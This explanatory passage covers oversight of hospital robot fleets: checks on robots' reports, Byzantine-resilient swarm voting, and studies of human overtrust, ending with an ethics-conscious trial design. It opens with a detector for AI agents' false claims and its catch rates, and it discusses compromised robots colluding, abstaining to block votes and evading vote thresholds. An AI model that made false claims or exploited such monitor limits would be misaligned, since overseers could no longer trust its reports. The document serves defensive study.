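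Software can also help choose what to inspect. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through a second language model and trained a detector for false claims on that model's internal features. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of ordinary turns, the detector caught 57 percent of the runs with false claims. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent, it caught 19 percent. Inspectors could use a detector like this to pick out suspicious deliveries, but they would still need random inspections to find the rest.

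Robots can also check one another's reports. If robot A reports that it is in the linen room and robot B's scanner detects it in the corridor, at least one of them is wrong. But B might have its own position wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show which robot is wrong.

Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, built a method on this kind of accusation. They assume that honest robots never accuse each other, so every accusation involves at least one bad robot. The software pairs accusers with the robots they accuse and ignores observations from both. In an example with seven robots, two sent false sightings of a target, and the others ended up ignoring those two and two honest robots. That loss may be acceptable in a large swarm, but a hospital with seven robots would do better to send someone to look.

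### When robots can outvote a faulty one

A vote works if enough robots can observe the same thing, most of them are sound, each has only one vote, and their errors are independent. Suppose three robots check whether a box is on a table and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two make the same mistake:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

A compromised robot is harder to outvote than a broken one because it can stay silent or coordinate with others. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires votes from two-thirds of the swarm for a decision and weights each robot's vote by its reputation. With 12 equal votes and three attackers, a decision needs eight votes. The attackers can't win with their three votes, and they can't block a decision by abstaining because the other nine robots can still supply eight. If the rule required ten votes,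 the attackers could block every decision by abstaining, and if it required only three, they could win on their own.

The guarantee holds as long as attackers control no more than a third of the votes. Pacheco and colleagues tested it with 12 small robots that had to identify a coloured landmark. Up to four of the robots worked together to mislead or obstruct the others. The swarm rejected every false proposal from the attackers. Ordinary faults, such as poor colour readings, also led to two rejected proposals. The system treats faults and attacks alike, so losing a vote doesn't show that a robot has been compromised.

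A vote also should not automatically remove a robot. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), a simulated swarm voted out suspected bad members while new robots kept joining, half of them bad on average. One rule flagged estimates that were too close to the group's average, since colluding robots might copy it. Honest robots' estimates also moved close to the average as the robots came to agree, and the swarm removed many of them.

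Adding more voters doesn't correct an error in shared software. Suppose an update makes every robot read an empty table as "box present" in 2 percent of cases, for example when light reflects off a metal top. In those cases all three robots will agree on the wrong answer, so the majority will be wrong at least 2 percent of the time, even with a hundred robots. A differently built robot that sees the empty table correctly will lose the vote. In a system like Swarm Oracle, it would also lose reputation and have less influence on the next vote.

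Pacheco and colleagues recommend using robots from different owners to guard against errors in one party's design or programming. A hospital can do something similar by mixing manufacturers, although two manufacturers may use the same scanner or open-source software. A scale under the table is a better check on three cameras than a fourth camera would be, because reflections don't affect a scale.

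Voting is also limited to what other robots can observe. They can see where a robot is and whether its tray is empty, but they can't measure its battery or test its brakes, so the hospital still needs the discharge meter and the technician for those checks. When robots or sensors disagree about something that affects safety, fleet control should keep the robot stopped until someone has inspected it, even if the majority report no problem.

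## Measuring whether coworkers rely on the right robots

A robot can pass all of these tests and still leave people in danger. Suppose its front scanner fails, and within a second its lamp turns amber and its screen shows "scanner fault, keep clear". The report is true, but a nurse may miss it or misread the colour. She may ignore it because she has walked past amber lamps a dozen times without harm, or she may believe it but have no other way to reach her patient. In each case she ends up in front of a robot that can't detect her. A hospital can find out whether this happens only by measuring what people do.

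### What trust ratings miss

Questionnaires are easy to run and can reveal why someone avoids a robot, but ratings also change for reasons that have little to do with the robot's reliability. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that drops in reliability affected trust, but that people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, people's trust before a failure helped predict their rating after it, while the number of failures they had already seen did not.

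Explanations can also keep trust ratings up. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people carried out a virtual military mission with a robot that left its planned path. Trust fell if the robot gave no explanation and stayed stable if it gave one. The explanation helped about equally whether the detour turned out better or worse than the plan, so a stable rating did not show which had happened.

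An average trust score can also hide good judgement. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed rail signallers about software that sets routes for trains and found that their overall trust was neutral. They all agreed that the software performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. If they use it in normal running and take over during disruption, their reliance may be close to ideal, even though a neutral score looks disappointing.

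Comprehension questions, such as "What does the amber lamp mean, and what should you do?", quickly reveal a misread colour code. But someone who answers correctly in a training room may still miss the lamp on a busy ward. Observing behaviour avoids this problem, although the same action can have several causes:

| Behaviour | Sign of reliance | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The nurse doesn't look at the table after a "delivered" report | She is too busy |
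| Stepping aside | She walks close in front of a parked robot | The corridor leaves no room |
| Taking over | She leaves a slow delivery to the robot | Nobody has shown her how to cancel it |
| Handing over work | She gives the robot an urgent sample | No other robot is free |

Observers should therefore record the circumstances and later ask some of the people why they acted as they did. They can collect much of the other data from the robots' logs. Because surveys interrupt people's work, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, searched data from an earlier experiment for signs of falling trust. They found two promising measures.

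### Comparing reliance on healthy and faulty robots

A simple measure of whether people rely on the right robots is

reliance gap = share of healthy robots relied on − share of faulty robots relied on

Suppose a hospital tries two status displays. With display A, coworkers rely on 90 percent of the healthy robots they meet and 80 percent of the faulty ones, a gap of 10 points. With display B, they rely on 85 percent of the healthy robots and 20 percent of the faulty ones, a gap of 65 points. The table assumes that 5 percent of encounters are with a faulty robot.

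| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance gap | 10 points | 65 points |
| Reliance on all robots | 89.5% | 81.75% |
| Healthy robots relied on, per 1,000 encounters | 855 | 807.5 |
| Faulty robots relied on, per 1,000 encounters | 40 | 10 |

Most encounters are with healthy robots, so a general trust score mainly reflects those encounters. If people's ratings follow how often they rely on the robots overall, display A will have the higher mean trust score, even though its users rely on four times as many faulty robots.

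Whether display A is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. Using display B prevents 30 mistaken acts of reliance but loses 47.5 useful ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a correct decision. Display A is therefore slightly better for the packer, who saves three minutes by relying on the robot correctly and wastes two by relying on it mistakenly, while display B is far better if the robot could run someone over.

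The hospital should also publish both shares, because the gap between them is zero whether people rely on every robot or on none. "Faulty" must also refer to the function that matters for the decision. A robot with a broken tray sensor may be safe to walk past but a poor choice for delivering medicines.

Display B's 20 percent includes faults that the robot never reported. If robots miss 8 percent of faults, and people rely on robots with missed faults as often as on healthy ones, the missed faults account for 0.08 × 85 = 6.8 of the 20 points. The other 13.2 points come from the 92 percent of faults that robots reported, so people still rely on about 14 percent of the robots showing a warning. Better sensors would reduce the 6.8 points, while a clearer display or more training might reduce the 13.2.

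### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, guiding half of them poorly. For that half, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway people had come in through.

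All 26 participants followed the robot, whether it had guided them well or badly, so the gap in reliance was zero. Each group had only 13 people, but a result of 13 out of 13 still puts the true rate at about 79 percent or higher, with 95 percent confidence. In further exploratory tests, a researcher told several participants that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

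An online study had suggested that people would be more careful. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes one experiment with 106 people and another with 129. Each participant went through two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. When the robot guided them poorly, self-reported trust fell by 53 percent.

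Trust and the decision to use the robot were strongly correlated in the maze (0.745). But if half of the people report trust and half use the robot, a correlation of that size means the two measures differ for about one person in eight. People were also slow to recognise some failures. In a pilot test, some participants followed the robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

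People in the maze decided whether to rely on the robot before they set off, while people in the smoke had to decide on the spot. That may explain part of the difference. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot's apparent authority in an emergency may also explain some of it. But Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another research group's simulated evacuation in which a robot influenced only about 12 percent of people to follow it.

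More recent work has not settled the question. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' 2026 experiment, trust ratings fell after the first failure, as they did in the maze, but ratings don't show whether people would have followed the robot through smoke. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) responds cautiously to the earlier result without retesting it, citing overtrust as one reason for evacuation robots to keep out of people's way rather than lead them. *When Robots Say No* reviews evidence that decisions to delegate depend on people's judgements of a robot's ability and intent as well as on overall trust. It suggests that after a setback, "good enough" trust may be a safer aim than full recovery.

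### Showing how confidence changes

People in the smoke had to judge the robot by its past behaviour. A display can instead show the system's confidence at each moment.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a flight simulator, with a decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other fifteen also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

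Stalls test a display better than ratings do because they show whether the information helped when it mattered. However, the pilots were experts watching one aid, and a nurse passing several robots has less time to read a changing figure. The figure must also be calibrated.

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) studied a similar display for people supervising a robot, and measured trust during each run. Ratings taken only at the end did not show the trust people had lost after early failures. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. An evaluation based only on a questionnaire could have missed this effect, just as distracted walkers' ratings did not reflect the benefit of clearer motion in the 2026 hallway study.

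### When one failure affects trust in the whole fleet

To rely on the right robots, a coworker must be able to tell which ones are reliable. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one was right only 70 percent of the time. Students could accept a drone's answer immediately or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds.

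Students who had no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often, even when one was unreliable. Shaw calls this system-wide trust. It wastes effort on the reliable drones and leaves the unreliable one checked too little. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, note that earlier studies also found people apply trust broadly.

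Other students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every answer. Their trust ratings then matched the drones' reliability better, but their performance hardly improved. A hospital that measured only trust would therefore overestimate how much this information improves performance.

Experience may help people judge each robot separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. But the pilots' job was to compare the drones, and a packer busy filling boxes has little reason to compare robots.

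People can also prefer one robot for reasons unrelated to its reliability. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues, 2024), 22 people searched a room for imaginary gas leaks with two small robots that researchers steered by remote control. Participants tended to work more with the robot that moved around the room in the same direction as they did. They saw the robots partly as individuals and partly as a single "system".

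Half of the participants lost communication with both robots for three minutes. The tablet showed "Possible communications problem", but participants' explanations ranged from a signal fault to the robots being rude or selfish. Because the cause was unclear, they could not know whether to blame one robot, both robots or the network.

Distrust can also spread by word of mouth. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and robots, includes indirect as well as direct experience. A nurse who has never used robot 12 may avoid it because a colleague had trouble with it, or avoid every robot because the colleague didn't say which one it was.

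### When distrusting the other robots is right

Losing trust in the whole fleet after one failure is sometimes reasonable, because robots share software and parts. Suppose a robot normally has a 1 percent chance of a scanner fault on a given day. Robot 12's scanner fails, and past repairs suggest a 30 percent chance that the cause is a recent update installed on every robot. If it is, each of the other robots has a 20 percent chance of the same fault that day. The chance for any one of them is now

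0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

or almost seven times the usual figure, so coworkers should be more careful around all of them. If a technician finds that a trolley cracked robot 12's scanner, the chance for the others returns to 1 percent. If instead a second robot, checked the same day, has the fault too, the chance that the update is to blame rises to

(0.3 × 0.20) / (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 90%

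The hospital can measure how far distrust spreads by comparing reliance on healthy robots before and after another robot fails. A drop from 85 to 60 percent would be wasteful after the trolley accident but sensible while the update was under suspicion. Once the technician finds the cause and tells everyone, reliance on the unaffected robots should recover.

To make this possible, each robot needs a large number on every side, and the same number should appear in its messages and on the supervisor's screen. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a tablet interface that does something similar for nine robots. A small panel follows each robot on the screen and shows an error message if the robot malfunctions, and a list at the side marks the faulty robots. The study compared ways for operators to communicate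 with one another, so it doesn't show how much the panels helped. Coworkers without a tablet need to see the number on the robot itself.

The message should also state how far the fault extends, as far as anyone knows:

- "Robot 12 only: cracked scanner. Robot 12 is out of service."
- "Robots 3, 12 and 19: same scanner model. Keep clear until a technician has checked them."
- "All robots: fault after today's update. Use another way to send urgent samples."
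- "Corridor C: poor wireless signal. Any robot may stop here."
- "Robot 12: cause unknown. The other robots have not been checked."

Saying "other robots not affected" before anyone had checked would be overclaiming, though the last message may look needlessly worrying without it. Fleet control can suggest which robots share a part or software version if the hospital keeps accurate records of both.

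### What a laboratory or video can't show

Laboratories let researchers change one thing at a time, but people may behave differently when an experimenter is watching. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists possible reasons the people in the smoke followed the robot. They may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

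Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in emergencies, when people are often tense, confused and inattentive. Wacquez and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on scripted scenarios, often in online videos, because these scenarios reveal little about how trust develops in natural settings. Museum visitors, for example, were much worse at understanding a robot's signals than people who watched the same signals in online videos.

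A short session also can't show what coworkers do in their sixth week, after hundreds of uneventful encounters, or whether a manager's expectations lead a nurse who is short of time to use a robot she distrusts. A video can test whether people understand a warning, but not whether they would walk past the robot despite the warning.

### Designing a trial at work

A hospital could compare displays A and B over eight weeks with 40 coworkers, half experienced with the robots and half new to them. Everyone gets the same basic training, and the first two weeks let the novelty wear off. Half the wards then use display A for three weeks and display B for three, and the other half use them in the opposite order. The hospital should keep the results for experienced and new staff separate, since new staff may misread a lamp that experienced staff understand but no longer notice.

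To get enough results, the researchers inject harmless faults. They might unplug a robot's scanner after disconnecting its wheel motors, so that the fault is real but the robot can't move, or tie a bag of spare linen to the tray, so that the robot reports "not delivered". Some faults should occur in quiet periods and others when the ward is noisy or the coworker is on the phone or carrying something. Observers compare each encounter with a faulty robot to encounters with healthy robots in similar conditions. Where possible, they should judge what the coworker did from video with the lamp blurred, so that knowing about the fault doesn't influence them.

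If each person meets four of these faults, two with each display, the trial will produce 80 results per display. An observed reliance rate of 20 percent on faulty robots would then have a margin of error of about 9 points. The trial could easily distinguish 20 percent from 80 percent, but not from 30 percent. The real margin is wider because results from the same person are not fully independent. More faults per person would narrow it but could make coworkers unusually watchful. With 20 robot encounters per shift, four faults in 30 shifts are less than 1 percent of encounters.

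To test reactions to faults that robots don't report, the researchers would have to make a robot send false reports. They should do this only with test parcels that nobody needs, and tell the coworker about it the same day. False signals can have lasting effects on trust. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* tested signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians. Mean trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after people saw the signals work, then fell to 4.04 after they had also seen malfunctions.

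Someone who ignores "keep clear" during a harmless fault may learn to ignore it when the robot can move. A researcher should therefore speak to that person before the end of the shift. Because this conversation could affect how the person responds to later faults, the analysis should give special attention to each person's first encounter.

Coworkers should agree to this in advance. They need to know that some faults will be deliberate, though not which ones, and that they must treat every warning as real. Managers should not learn who refused or how any individual behaved, because staff may otherwise feel forced to take part or fear for their jobs. Patients and visitors have not agreed to take part, so researchers should keep deliberate faults out of public corridors and away from urgent deliveries.

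Finally, the hospital needs a written rule for stopping the trial. An injury, a near miss, a failed protective stop or a delay to a patient's care should end it immediately. The hospital might also withdraw one display early, for example if 10 or more of the first 20 people who meet a deliberate "keep clear" warning come within two metres of the robot. If only 20 percent of people ignore the warning, and they decide independently, the chance of withdrawing the display by mistake is about 0.3 percent. If 80 percent ignore it, the hospital will almost certainly withdraw the display. A safety officer who doesn't work for the robot's supplier should make that decision, since the supplier may have a financial interest in continuing.
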